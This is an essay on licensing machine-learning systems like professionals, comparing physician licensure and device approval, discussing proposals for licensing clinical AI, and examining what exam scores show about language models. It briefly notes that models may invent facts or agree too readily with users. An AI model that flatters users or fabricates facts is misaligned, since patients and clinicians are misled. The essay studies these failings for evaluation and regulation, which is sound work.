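# Licensing machine-learning systems like professionals, and specifying where they may operate

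## How people are licensed and how products are approved

A professional licence is permission from an authority to do a defined kind of work under stated conditions, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. Physicians, pilots and drivers need one. For a machine, a regulator or testing body instead checks the maker's design against a standard, and the maker then sells copies. Machine-learning systems fit neither arrangement neatly, because they are manufactured goods but some of them do work that a person would need a licence to do, such as diagnosing illness or driving a car. Researchers and regulators have begun to ask whether the methods professions use to admit, limit and remove their members would also work for software.

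*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) dates some of the earliest known rules governing a profession, which imposed fees on medical practitioners, to around 2000 BCE. The guilds of medieval Europe set terms for apprenticeship and entry, largely to control trade. By 2015 estimates, more than 1,100 occupations in the United States require a licence, covering about 30% of workers. The modern justification is that licensing protects the public, because patients cannot easily tell a competent surgeon from an incompetent one and the harm may be permanent. Critics reply that licences also keep competitors out. In one Utah case, a court agreed with them, holding that the public did not need the cosmetology board's protection from African hair braiding.

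A licence is permission to practise, granted by a government body, and a person may not practise without it. Certification is a formal statement by a competent body that a person, product or process meets a stated standard. For people, it usually comes from a professional association and is usually voluntary. Credentialing means checking someone's qualifications, including any licences and certificates. Margolis and colleagues warn that the line between mandatory licence and voluntary certificate is "somewhat tenuous". Teachers, for example, often cannot work without certification, so it is effectively a licence. In aviation, too, "certification" covers approvals that the law requires.

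### A physician's path

American medicine has all the stages of a professional licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) serves the state authorities that license doctors. According to its *About Physician Licensure*, the path begins with a degree from an accredited medical school, which typically takes four years after a first degree. The degree alone does not give a graduate the right to practise.

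Candidates must also pass a national examination in several parts. The organisers of the most common one, the USMLE, expect students to take Step 1 in the second year of medical school, the clinical-knowledge part of Step 2 in the fourth, and Step 3 during residency. Many state boards cap the number of attempts, and most set a time limit for completing all the parts, so that candidates' knowledge is still current when they are licensed.

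Residency is a period of supervised practice in which qualified people check the candidate's decisions before letting them work independently. It lasts roughly three to seven years, depending on the specialty. Most boards issue residents a training permit that is valid only within the supervised programme. Every board requires at least one year of this training before granting a full licence, and some require two or three.

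The state board then verifies the degree and the training, searches a disciplinary database, and asks about health, work history and criminal convictions. Garvey (2026) explains in *Medical licensing requirements* that a doctor needs a separate licence for each state, even for telemedicine, although a compact between states now speeds up the paperwork. The licence covers the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", so a psychiatrist and a heart surgeon hold the same permission. The law does not require specialty certification, but most doctors obtain it because hospitals and others expect it.

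Hospitals limit which procedures a licensed doctor may perform there by granting "privileges", which are permissions for particular procedures. CMS (2008), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tells medical staff in its guidance for hospital inspections to judge a practitioner's competence for "each task or activity". A doctor who wants to do something beyond the usual list needs a new appraisal and the approval of the hospital's governing body. A hospital may not grant privileges for a procedure it does not carry out, however skilled the applicant, so the permission depends on the place as well as the person. StatPearls, a medical reference work, gives the example of a general surgeon who phones the operating room at night wanting to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm, which is normally a vascular surgeon's job. The nurse needs to be able to look up whether this surgeon may do it. Even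 a newly trained vascular surgeon works under the observation of a proctor for the first 5 to 15 cases.

Doctors renew their state licence every one or two years, and nearly all states require proof of continuing education. Hospitals also run their own reviews, which CMS recommends at least every 24 months. Staff look at patient outcomes and the quality of specific work, and may add or remove privileges. For example, a surgeon can gain a privilege after learning a new operation, or lose several after developing Parkinson's disease.

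A complaint against a doctor can lead to an investigation, a hearing and a disciplinary order. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists the possible orders, which range from a reprimand or a fine through probation and restriction (loss of the right to prescribe, for instance) to suspension and revocation. Doctors have a right to due process, but a board can suspend a licence at once where patients face immediate harm. When one state disciplines a doctor, the federation notifies within 24 hours the other states where that doctor holds a licence. Malpractice claims are handled separately and are poor evidence of incompetence, since insurers often settle for their own reasons.

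Enforcement varies widely among state medical boards. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook counted 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 physicians. Ohio's rate was 1.82 and neighbouring Indiana's was 0.17. They attribute the whole gap to the boards because they assume that doctors are about equally good everywhere. That assumption may be a little too strong, but it is hard to believe that Ohio's doctors misbehave almost eleven times as often as Indiana's. They also left probation out of the count, because boards cannot enforce most of its conditions.

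### How a product gets approved

To get a product approved, its maker fixes a design and declares its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which it seeks approval. Tests then compare the design with a standard. If the design passes, the approval covers every identical copy, without the individual examination that a board would give each doctor.

Medical software is approved as a product. According to *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026), any system with a clinical purpose is a medical device, whatever technology it runs on, and needs approval before clinical use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three routes to market for such devices: 510(k) clearance, for a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale; De Novo classification, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, the most demanding. By September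 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None used generative AI or a large language model. So product approval can handle large numbers of narrow tools. Language models may be absent because a system that answers almost any question is hard to fit to a declared use, or because few makers have applied.

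Other industries set stricter standards where a failure could do more harm. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compiles rough targets. Aviation tolerates about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk equipment and one in a billion hours for the most critical. Car engineers rate each possible failure by its severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether a driver could regain control. An airbag that goes off by itself falls in the strictest class, and the loss of both rear lights falls in the least strict. Engineers can meet a strict target with less reliable components by adding independent duplicates or by restricting where the product operates, such as limiting a driverless car to dry, sunny places.

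Industries also differ in when they look for faults. Drug companies start with many candidates, most of which fail during development, whereas nuclear engineers estimate the likelihood of failure before a plant starts up. Regulators of driverless cars have allowed small numbers of vehicles onto the road in confined areas and watched what happened, much like issuing a learner's permit.

### Why learned behaviour resists specification

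In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. Lohn uses the example of automatic braking, where designers decide how the car should respond to a given radar reading at a given speed and write that decision into code. Reviewers can then check the code against the decision. A machine-learning system gets its rules from examples. Engineers choose a mathematical form with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run examples through it, such as photographs with correct labels. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting table of numbers is very large and may recognise pedestrians well, but no line in it corresponds to the instruction "brake for a pedestrian".

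The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) describes how aircraft engineers normally work down from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for each system and then each component, justifying every level by the one above. When a component is "learned, rather than designed", engineers can still check that the chip runs the network correctly, but they cannot trace the network's weights to any requirement, which is a serious loss for anyone who has to approve the system. Engineers may also be unable to list in advance the ways the network could misbehave.

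The remaining option is testing, but a test only covers the conditions its designers thought to include. This leads to the problem of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Lohn illustrates this with published results for Deep Speech 2, an early neural speech recogniser. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, it got 5.15% of words wrong, slightly better than human transcribers at 5.83%. On real recordings with background noise, its error rate rose to 21.59%, while the humans' rose to 11.84%.

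Lohn also tested five image-recognition networks on a thousand photographs that he had blurred, darkened, speckled or partly covered. Accuracy usually declined gradually, though some distortions caused a sharper fall, and many small blotches did more damage than one large blotch hiding the same area. He concluded that such systems were less brittle than their reputation suggested. The result is useful but limited, because an experimenter who adds blur knows exactly how much there is, while a hospital that buys a new scanner doesn't know how much its images are distorted. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) is more pessimistic. It divides clinical work into an enormous number of combinations of circumstances and argues that success in one gives "minimal evidence" of success in another. This framework is theoretical and has not yet been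 tried on particular clinical systems. It is hard to say what a passed test entitles a system to do, largely because these two views differ on how well performance carries over to new conditions.

### Product or operator

Safety rules have long treated equipment and the people who run it separately. A machine that does an operator's job could in principle be regulated as either, and Lohn asked in 2020 which approach suits AI. He called licensing AI as an operator "a promising direction of study" but did not expect it soon, and preferred software standards for the time being. Operator rules do not transfer easily to AI because they assume a human candidate, with hours of experience and fitness for duty. Human operators also vary, so they are unlikely to all fail in the same way at once, but each would need separate testing, which is too expensive to do in depth. Copies of a program are identical,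 so testers can examine one exhaustively, and they should, because any flaw they miss will be in every copy.

A machine approved as a component must also meet a much stricter standard than a person licensed for the same task. Lohn calculates that a system classifying ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even aviation's most lenient hourly failure target. The best image classifiers of 2020 were right on the first guess less than nine times in ten, though they outperformed people on the same benchmark. No human could meet the software standard either, but nobody requires humans to, because engineers have spent a century designing critical systems to allow for human error.

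Lohn was writing about systems that did one thing, such as labelling pictures or transcribing speech. His case for exhaustive testing is weaker for a system that converses with patients, where the possible inputs have no obvious limit. Regulators have nonetheless mostly treated AI systems as products. The FAA tells its staff and industry to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". Its reason is that calling an AI a "copilot" obscures the designer's responsibility and leads pilots to expect human mistakes from a machine that makes different kinds. Even so, the agency suggests that systems that keep learning in service might need "recurrent certification", which is close to what pilots and doctors undergo. Product approval is also unsettled in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report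 of a three-year project, still finds uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

Medicine has so far avoided the question of whether to license AI by keeping a licensed person in charge. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that existing rules require a professional to stay accountable for patient-facing decisions at all times, and FDA draft guidance of January 2025 assumed that a human makes the final clinical decision. But a pilot scheme in Utah now lets AI prescribe. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) warns that when AI acts in this way, oversight designed for advisory tools leaves the clinician liable for what the machine does. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that even when a doctor signs off, licensing law has no way to express what the signature vouches for if a model did the substantive work.

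A regulator can borrow the checks used for human operators without deciding whether a machine counts as an operator. The maker can stay accountable, as the FAA wants, while the system goes through something like a doctor's probation. It is then useful to consider separately how each of a licence's five parts would apply to a machine: a test, supervised practice, scope, renewal and enforcement. An exam written for people may measure something different when a machine takes it. For supervised practice, someone must decide how many correct judgements the system has to make before it can work unsupervised. To set a scope, engineers have to write down the conditions in which the system works, including many that a doctor would recognise without a list. Renewal rules must account for software updates, because a maker can use one to replace the licence holder overnight. Enforcement must account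 for design faults, because suspending one copy for such a fault means suspending them all.

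## What a licence for a machine would contain

The US military looked into licensing machines years before the main medical proposals appeared. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, whether licensing could help with autonomous systems such as drones that plan their own routes. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) thought it could, mainly because conventional testing would not be enough. Conventional tests check that a machine carries out commands faithfully. An autonomous system also generates its own commands, in surroundings that nobody can list in full, and if it learns in service, it may respond differently next month to the same input.

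The proposed licence is modelled on the driver's licence. An authority lets someone drive based on evidence such as the applicant's age, a road test, a driving record and perhaps a course. This evidence gives enough assurance for the purpose without proving that the driver is safe. The permission is only as broad as the evidence, so a car licence does not cover buses. Similarly, a military authority would license a system for specific missions and environments, under a stated plan for how people will work with it. The authority could first clear a drone for light winds over flat ground, for instance, then widen the licence as evidence came in.

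### Claim, evidence and argument

Developers would present their evidence in what Tate and colleagues call a dependability case. This is a broader version of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Developers start with a claim, such as "The system will not crash into obstacles", and break it down into smaller claims, such as that the system can detect man-made structures in flight. They then present evidence and argue that it supports the claim. The evidence may be test results, mathematical proofs about the code, the development methods used, or the system's record in similar conditions. A thousand clean flights over desert are evidence about avoiding obstacles, but developers would still have to argue that those flights are relevant to flying through a city.

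Testers also need a way to tell good behaviour from bad, which the framework calls a "normative oracle". Tate and colleagues compare its components to an exam's "answer key", "grader" and "score": a standard of desirable behaviour, a method of comparing the system's behaviour with it, and a way of expressing the result. The testers need not know the best action beforehand. Choosing a route over rough ground is hard, but a route was clearly bad if the vehicle ends up stuck in a ditch. Some oracles automatically check a voltage or an airspeed, and others rely on expert opinion. Medicine would probably need many that rely on experts, since a patient's recovery or death doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good.

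Engineers can build an oracle into the product as a run-time monitor, a separate check on the running system that triggers a fallback when something goes wrong. The monitor then needs its own outside check. On the Boeing 787, developers moved a test for misaligned transponder data into the software that handled such errors, but set no new standard for how that software should behave. As a result, they did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the aircraft's system took to recover.

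In a later summary, *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) asked testers to examine a system's reasoning as well as its actions. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it, lacked the information that trees are solid, planned its path badly, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. A certifier who can distinguish these cases has better grounds for trusting the vehicle in untested situations. This standard is good but demanding. Engineers can apply it to a vehicle with separate modules for vision and planning, but a single large network may have no clear point where seeing ends and planning begins.

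Tate and colleagues expected that testing might never end for systems that learn. Each time learning changed a system's behaviour, the authority would have to license the new configuration, either at fixed intervals or when a monitor detected the system drifting from its standard. If the system had got worse, its operators might be able to reset it to the version they first received. Ordinary upgrades would also require new tests. Changing the requirements during development would take a "double effort" to alter the design and to license it.

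The authors acknowledged that military requirements were usually too incomplete or ambiguous to turn into an automatic oracle, and they judged existing methods insufficient for fielding systems that learn. The framework is most useful as an account of what a licensing authority would need to know. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the model's makers have no complete list of what it is supposed to do.

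### Why the medical proposals turn away from device approval

In medicine, the idea of licensing AI came from frustration with the rules for devices. David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel suggested in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that regulators might treat clinical generative AI more like a clinician than a device. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues described what that could involve, and argued that generative models strain a system that the FDA has used mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks.

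*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises their reasons. Device reviewers assess a fixed version once, but developers keep altering generative models. A device is also labelled for a narrow use, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions, while one general-purpose model might read a scan, work out a dose and counsel the patient. Finally, the device rules are written for products controlled by a single manufacturer. With generative AI, one company may train the base model, another may fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), and others may add plug-ins, so it is unclear who should answer to the regulator.

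Some of these reasons support a licence better than others. A board that licensed a model in January would also face a different model in June, and it would have just as much trouble working out which of several companies to hold responsible. Breadth is the better argument, because a medical licence already covers a very wide range of work. But the proposals limit the machine's licence to listed functions, which someone still has to specify.

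Device approval does not exclude language models altogether. The FDA cleared the first device software with a language model that patients use directly in July 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, although The Medical Futurist's September count of the agency's list showed no such software. A maker can evidently fit a language model to a declared purpose by narrowing the product enough. The case for licensing is therefore strongest for products that their makers want to keep broad.

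### The model as a junior clinician

Bressman and colleagues present their proposal in a table that compares a clinician's licence with one for generative AI. The full comparison is published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow.

The first row covers entry. In place of a clinician's degree and examinations, an AI system would take "AI national board examinations", technical tests of competencies defined in advance, and then serve a "residency" in accredited health systems with AI expertise. The word "residency" is a little misleading. A human resident learns from the work, but a model usually does so only if its developers retrain it, which makes it a slightly different model from the one that began the residency.

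Scope of practice is the list of acts a licence holder may perform, for whom, and with how much supervision. For a machine, a regulator would approve particular functions, such as interpreting images, for particular groups of patients, and would specify how closely a clinician must supervise each one. A physician's licence has no such list, so the closest human parallel is the physician assistant or nurse practitioner, who may work under a supervision or collaboration agreement.

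Each hospital would then decide what the system could do there, as it does when it grants privileges to surgeons. Its AI governance committee would vet the installation, choose which licensed functions to allow, and monitor local quality measures. If the results fell below a threshold, the committee could withdraw one function or switch the model off. This row may be the easiest to put into practice, because hospitals could start without waiting for a new law.

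An AI system would retake updated benchmarks every year for each competence, in place of continuing education, and the board would also receive measures of the system's clinical performance. Under discipline, the last row, new "digital boards" would handle complaints and could put a system on probation, demand a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence. They would keep a public database of disciplined models. Liability would move towards developers as systems gained autonomy.

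The comparison shows how the parts of a licence are arranged but doesn't specify pass marks, numbers of cases or the length of residency. In a Medscape article reposted as Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Bressman said it is not a step-by-step guide. He cared most about stronger oversight after release, which he did not consider a strength of the FDA.

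### A licence for one clinic

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel gave more definite licence terms in a JAMA article of April 2026 on AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. The article's opening, reproduced in Hodges (2026), *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, links such AI to the shortage of doctors. Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster can add only so much capacity, because there are too few of them. He thinks closing a gap of tens of thousands of physicians will require some systems to work with little or no supervision.

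In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how the licence would work for an AI system providing primary care in a rural health centre that had lost most or all of its doctors:

- The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty examinations to the same standard.
- It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while human clinicians reviewed the cases.
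- If it performed adequately, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
- The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout, and the system would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

The examination standard is higher than the one for people, since half of all test-takers score below the median and many of them become doctors. But an exam may be the wrong kind of test. Bressman (2026) wrote in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, published twelve days before the JAMA article, that passing a board-style exam was "no longer a meaningful benchmark". A model can do very well on the exam and still invent facts, agree too readily with the user or give unpredictable answers in practice. He wanted models tested for those failings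 before deployment.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, had made a similar point about Bressman's own proposal in the article that Awesome Capital reposted. He said that AI systems reach their answers so differently from people that adapting existing board questions would not be enough. He called the problem a "fragile frontier", meaning that a model may excel at one test and fail abysmally at another. Bergman's plan partly allows for this because passing the examination only admits a system to the supervised stage. But if nearly every good model can beat the median, the examination filters out very little, and the supervised stage has to screen out most of the unsuitable systems.

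### Objections to licensing

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called Bressman's proposal "a clever thought experiment" in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They saw advantages in its flexibility, particularly because generative models make errors that resemble human lapses of knowledge or judgement. But they thought existing rules could handle many single-purpose tools, and they expected that a central body would still have to examine each generative model's potential for harm before anyone used it. They also asked who would answer for a model's mistakes, and doubted whether a licensing system could acquire enough expertise in AI.

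Bressman and colleagues' proposal addresses central review by allowing the FDA to keep assessing models before release. Expertise is a harder problem, because medical boards know how to judge a doctor's conduct, but investigating a model's error could mean comparing software versions or working out which company's component failed. Utah already has companies piloting AI prescribing, yet slides the state prepared for a public meeting list the lack of any framework for competency, scope or oversight among the regulatory gaps.

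Some doctors oppose independent AI practitioners altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (March 2026), Tyroch asked the American Medical Association (AMA) to draft model laws that would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". A committee then recommended campaigning for a ban on AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool. According to the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), the delegates adopted a milder policy that autonomous tools should operate within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and asked the association to study licensure. That policy could accommodate a supervised system like Bressman's, but it is hard to reconcile with Bergman's unsupervised one.

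In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, defended keeping physicians in the loop by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but patients' current preferences don't establish which arrangement harms fewer of them, which is what a regulator needs to know. Doctors also have an economic interest in the answer, as critics of professional licensing have long pointed out.

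Emanuel, one of the licence's proposers, raises the opposite objection. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and colleagues (2026) argue that human supervision may make care worse. Medical Economics reports that they cite data suggesting that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, because people "correct" answers that were right. Two of the four authors are Khoslas, and the essay appears on the website of the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. The essay explicitly disagrees with Wachter, Emanuel's co-author on the licensing article, who expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class".

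If Emanuel is right, permanent supervision would be a mistake for some kinds of work, but temporary supervision would still make sense. The argument applies only where AI is consistently better, and someone has to check whether that is true of a particular system with real patients. Reviewers' judgements can help to measure the system even if their corrections do little for the patients.

### What exactly gets the licence

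The proposals differ on what an authority should license. A medical chatbot might run on one company's base model, which a second company has fine-tuned and a third has connected to a clinic's patient records. Two nurses might handle the cases it passes on. The authority could license the model, the finished product, the company that runs it, or the whole arrangement at that clinic.

Bressman and colleagues start with the base model. In Dattani's summary, its developer would seek a "core license" covering the competencies relevant to its intended scope, and individual hospitals would decide on local use. Doctors similarly hold a state licence and separate privileges at each hospital. This arrangement avoids examining the same model again for every customer. But a model, unlike a doctor, may not stay the same from one hospital to the next, because fine-tuning, new instructions or an added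 plug-in can change the behaviour that the examiners tested. If the model's weights are free to download, its original developer may not know who has altered it. The divided control that made device rules awkward is therefore a problem for a core licence too.

Bergman would license a system for use in a particular setting. He told Penn LDI that a recent White House order on reviewing powerful models before release works at the wrong level for autonomous clinical AI, because the clinical risk arises where someone deploys the model. He supports local checks by citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, as an example of why a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results with a hospital's own patients.

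Site-by-site licensing produces the most relevant evidence, but it could be expensive. If every clinic had to run its own residency, rural centres that have lost their doctors would need to find others to review the cases, perhaps remotely. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are lobbying for a single federal pathway to avoid facing different rules in every state. Bergman's compromise is a national standard of competence, with states adding rules on scope and supervision. Developers would then face one examination instead of fifty, but their systems would still need local trials.

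A fourth possibility is to license the company. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas. It would license the legal entity that operates a clinical AI service, at a level that depends on the system's autonomy and the patient's condition. Tools that only provide information would need no licence, while fully autonomous services would always need one. New licensees would normally spend two years on a provisional licence, during which the state could limit where they operate or how many patients they serve, or require physicians to confirm a certain number of decisions. A company that met human benchmarks could then operate statewide.

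One practical reason to license the company is that, unlike a model, it loses income when a board suspends it and can pay fines and compensation. But the company can change the model behind its service, so the bill requires each licensee to keep an unalterable copy of every version of its clinical logic for two years, which would let the state replay a decision. The bill exempts components the licensee cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, even though in many services that component would make the clinical judgement. A company could also start with little evidence. If the state missed its deadline for deciding on an application, the company could get a provisional licence for up to 90 days on its own sworn statement that it met the requirements.

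The military framework applies to the finished system, often including the people who work with it. Tate compares this with a car and its driver. The car's roadworthiness certificate does not cover off-road military operations, and the driver's licence does not cover motorcycles, so permission depends on the combination. He expects that authorities will sometimes certify only particular pairings of people and machines. In a clinic, replacing an experienced reviewing physician with a new nurse could therefore call for a new assessment, even if the software had not changed.

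## What professional examinations show about a model

A licensing examination lasts a few days at most, but examiners use it to predict how a candidate will perform over years of work. They have developed methods to justify that prediction, and courts sometimes check whether examiners followed them. All of these methods assume that the candidate is human. Bergman would use the median human score to decide which AI systems may start work, while Bressman thinks we can no longer learn much about a model from board-style exams. To judge between them, it helps to know how an exam is supposed to work and which of its assumptions don't hold for a language model.

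### How examiners justify a pass

Examiners begin with a job analysis, also called a practice analysis, to find out what practitioners do. In the simplest version that Margolis and colleagues describe, experts list the profession's tasks and a sample of practitioners rates each one for importance or frequency. A fuller version pairs each workplace with each skill, such as communicating in an emergency department, and lists the problems a practitioner has to solve there. Examiners should repeat the analysis every seven to ten years. In *Gulino*, a New York case that has run for more than two decades, a court rejected a teachers' test partly because its makers had not started from the tasks of teaching and had tried out the questions on college students instead of working teachers.

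No exam can cover everything, so examiners use the analysis to decide how many questions each area should get. The exam's questions are a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions.

The pass mark comes from expert judgement. In the widely used Angoff method, each member of a panel estimates the probability that a candidate who is only just competent would answer each question correctly. The examiners average the estimates for each question, and the sum of the averages is the score they expect from this candidate, which becomes the pass mark. If the averages on a five-question test are 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, the pass mark is 3.1 out of five, or 62%. Panellists can make these estimates because they have taught or supervised people at that level. They have no comparable experience of a barely competent language model, which may miss the question people find easiest and still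 answer the hardest one correctly.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane describes the reasoning from a score to a licence as four inferences, all of which must hold:

- Scoring: the marks reflect what the candidate did, under standard conditions and without having seen the questions beforehand.
- Generalisation: the candidate would have done about as well on other questions from the same pool.
- Extrapolation: people who do well on such questions also do well at work.
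- Use: the score is a good enough reason for the decision, such as granting a licence.

Extrapolation is the hardest to support. Researchers can't compare how people who passed and people who failed a licensing exam perform in practice, because those who fail never get to practise. They instead study voluntary specialty certificates, since doctors can see patients without one. Margolis and colleagues cite findings that board-certified internists were five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones, and that heart-attack patients treated by certified doctors had 19% lower mortality. Internists with exam scores in the top quarter also had 17% higher odds of following the guidelines for diabetes care than those in the bottom quarter. These findings are correlations, and Kane gives such studies little weight.

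The studies also cover only people who had been through medical school. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that a board exam comes after long training, so a person's good score usually implies expertise that the questions did not test. A doctor who can name the treatment for a collapsed lung, for example, has almost certainly also spent time with frightened patients. A language model's score does not imply such expertise, so researchers need to collect new evidence on whether exam scores predict how models perform in practice.

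### The scores

Language models went from failing these exams to passing them within months. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 trailed human test-takers by about 17% on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. The following March, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth. Tech Brew (2024) noted that its reported score of 297 out of 400 was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) found a similar jump on an exam for trainee plastic surgeons, where the share of correct answers rose from 51% to 78% and the ranking among residents rose from the 3rd percentile to the 97th. Percentiles can move this much when most candidates' scores are close together, so they are a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

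They also depend on who else sat the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no source in OpenAI's report for the "top tenth" claim. The figure roughly matched a chart from a February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates were retaking the exam after failing in July. He estimated GPT-4's percentile against more suitable groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
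|---|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 was therefore better than the median candidate but probably slightly worse than the median new lawyer. A rule that sets the standard at the median, as Bergman's does, has to specify whether it means the median candidate or the median new lawyer.

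Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result but doubted its essay marks, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that the graders did not use the standard marking guides for real bar exams. Martínez also found that the wording of the instructions changed GPT-4's multiple-choice score significantly. Examiners would therefore have to standardize the instructions as well as the questions, and the clinic would have to use the same instructions.

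By 2026, models routinely passed professional examinations. In September of that year, Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions from four public collections. On MedQA, a collection of 1,273 questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination, every model beat the human passing score of 60%, including a 2025 model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. Scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%, and the strongest models exceeded the human-expert baseline. All fourteen did worse on a set of clinical cases written for exam preparation, scoring between 57.4% and 89.1%. The study left out the most capable models of late 2026, so the highest achievable MedQA score was probably above 94.7%.

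### Knowledge, recognition and memory

A multiple-choice score shows how often a model chose the right option, but not how it got there. It may have worked through the case, picked an option because it looked like a typical answer, or seen the question in training. Researchers alter the questions to distinguish these possibilities. In *MedFuzz* (2024), a second language model added misleading details about the patient, such as hints that invoke stereotypes, without changing the correct answer. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", so the test-taker had to rule out every other option. This change reduced accuracy on general academic questions by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model.

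Some of the worst results were below random guessing, which suggests that they were partly due to models having learned to avoid "None of the others", which is seldom the right answer in real exams. The largest falls were in models like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old by then, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

In a simpler change, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from their medical questions and asked the models to answer in their own words. Another language model then judged whether each answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models specialised for medicine fell the most. Guessing explains part of the fall, since a candidate who knew 50.9% of the answers and picked at random among four options for the rest would score about 63%. The remaining 19 points are harder to interpret. The options may have helped the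 models recall the right answer or eliminate wrong ones, and some questions may not make complete sense without a list. People also find open questions harder, so the fall doesn't by itself distinguish models from doctors. But it suggests that the usual scores overstate how often a model would produce the right answer for a patient, when there are no options to choose from.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, shows how hard it is to find the cause of a wrong answer. All 28 models failed one question when they had to supply the answer themselves, but 27 got it right when the testers gave them a list of options. The models may have known the answer but worded it differently from the expected one, or the list may have made the question easier.

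Exam questions in the training data are a more basic threat, because Kane's scoring inference depends on the candidate not having seen them. Exams for people have the same problem on a smaller scale. The organisation behind the American bar exam once sued a test-preparation company after an investigation found about 100 stolen questions. A person can memorise some leaked questions, but a model's training data may include thousands, since the main collections of medical questions are public and widely copied. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argued that people should assume GPT-4 had seen all earlier bar exam questions with their answers, because OpenAI's documents mentioned no check for them.

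Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that models had memorized questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four. But they were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory of particular questions probably does not explain most of their score. A model may infer a question from unusual options, though, and failing to reconstruct one doesn't prove that the model never saw it. This evidence is reassuring enough for a research comparison, but a licensing authority would still want new questions, because a company selling a model has a reason to train it on the old ones.

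### From exam questions to patients

The best evidence on whether exam scores extrapolate comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study led from Oxford. Researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about conditions such as pneumonia and gallstones. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had decided the right answers in advance.

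When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

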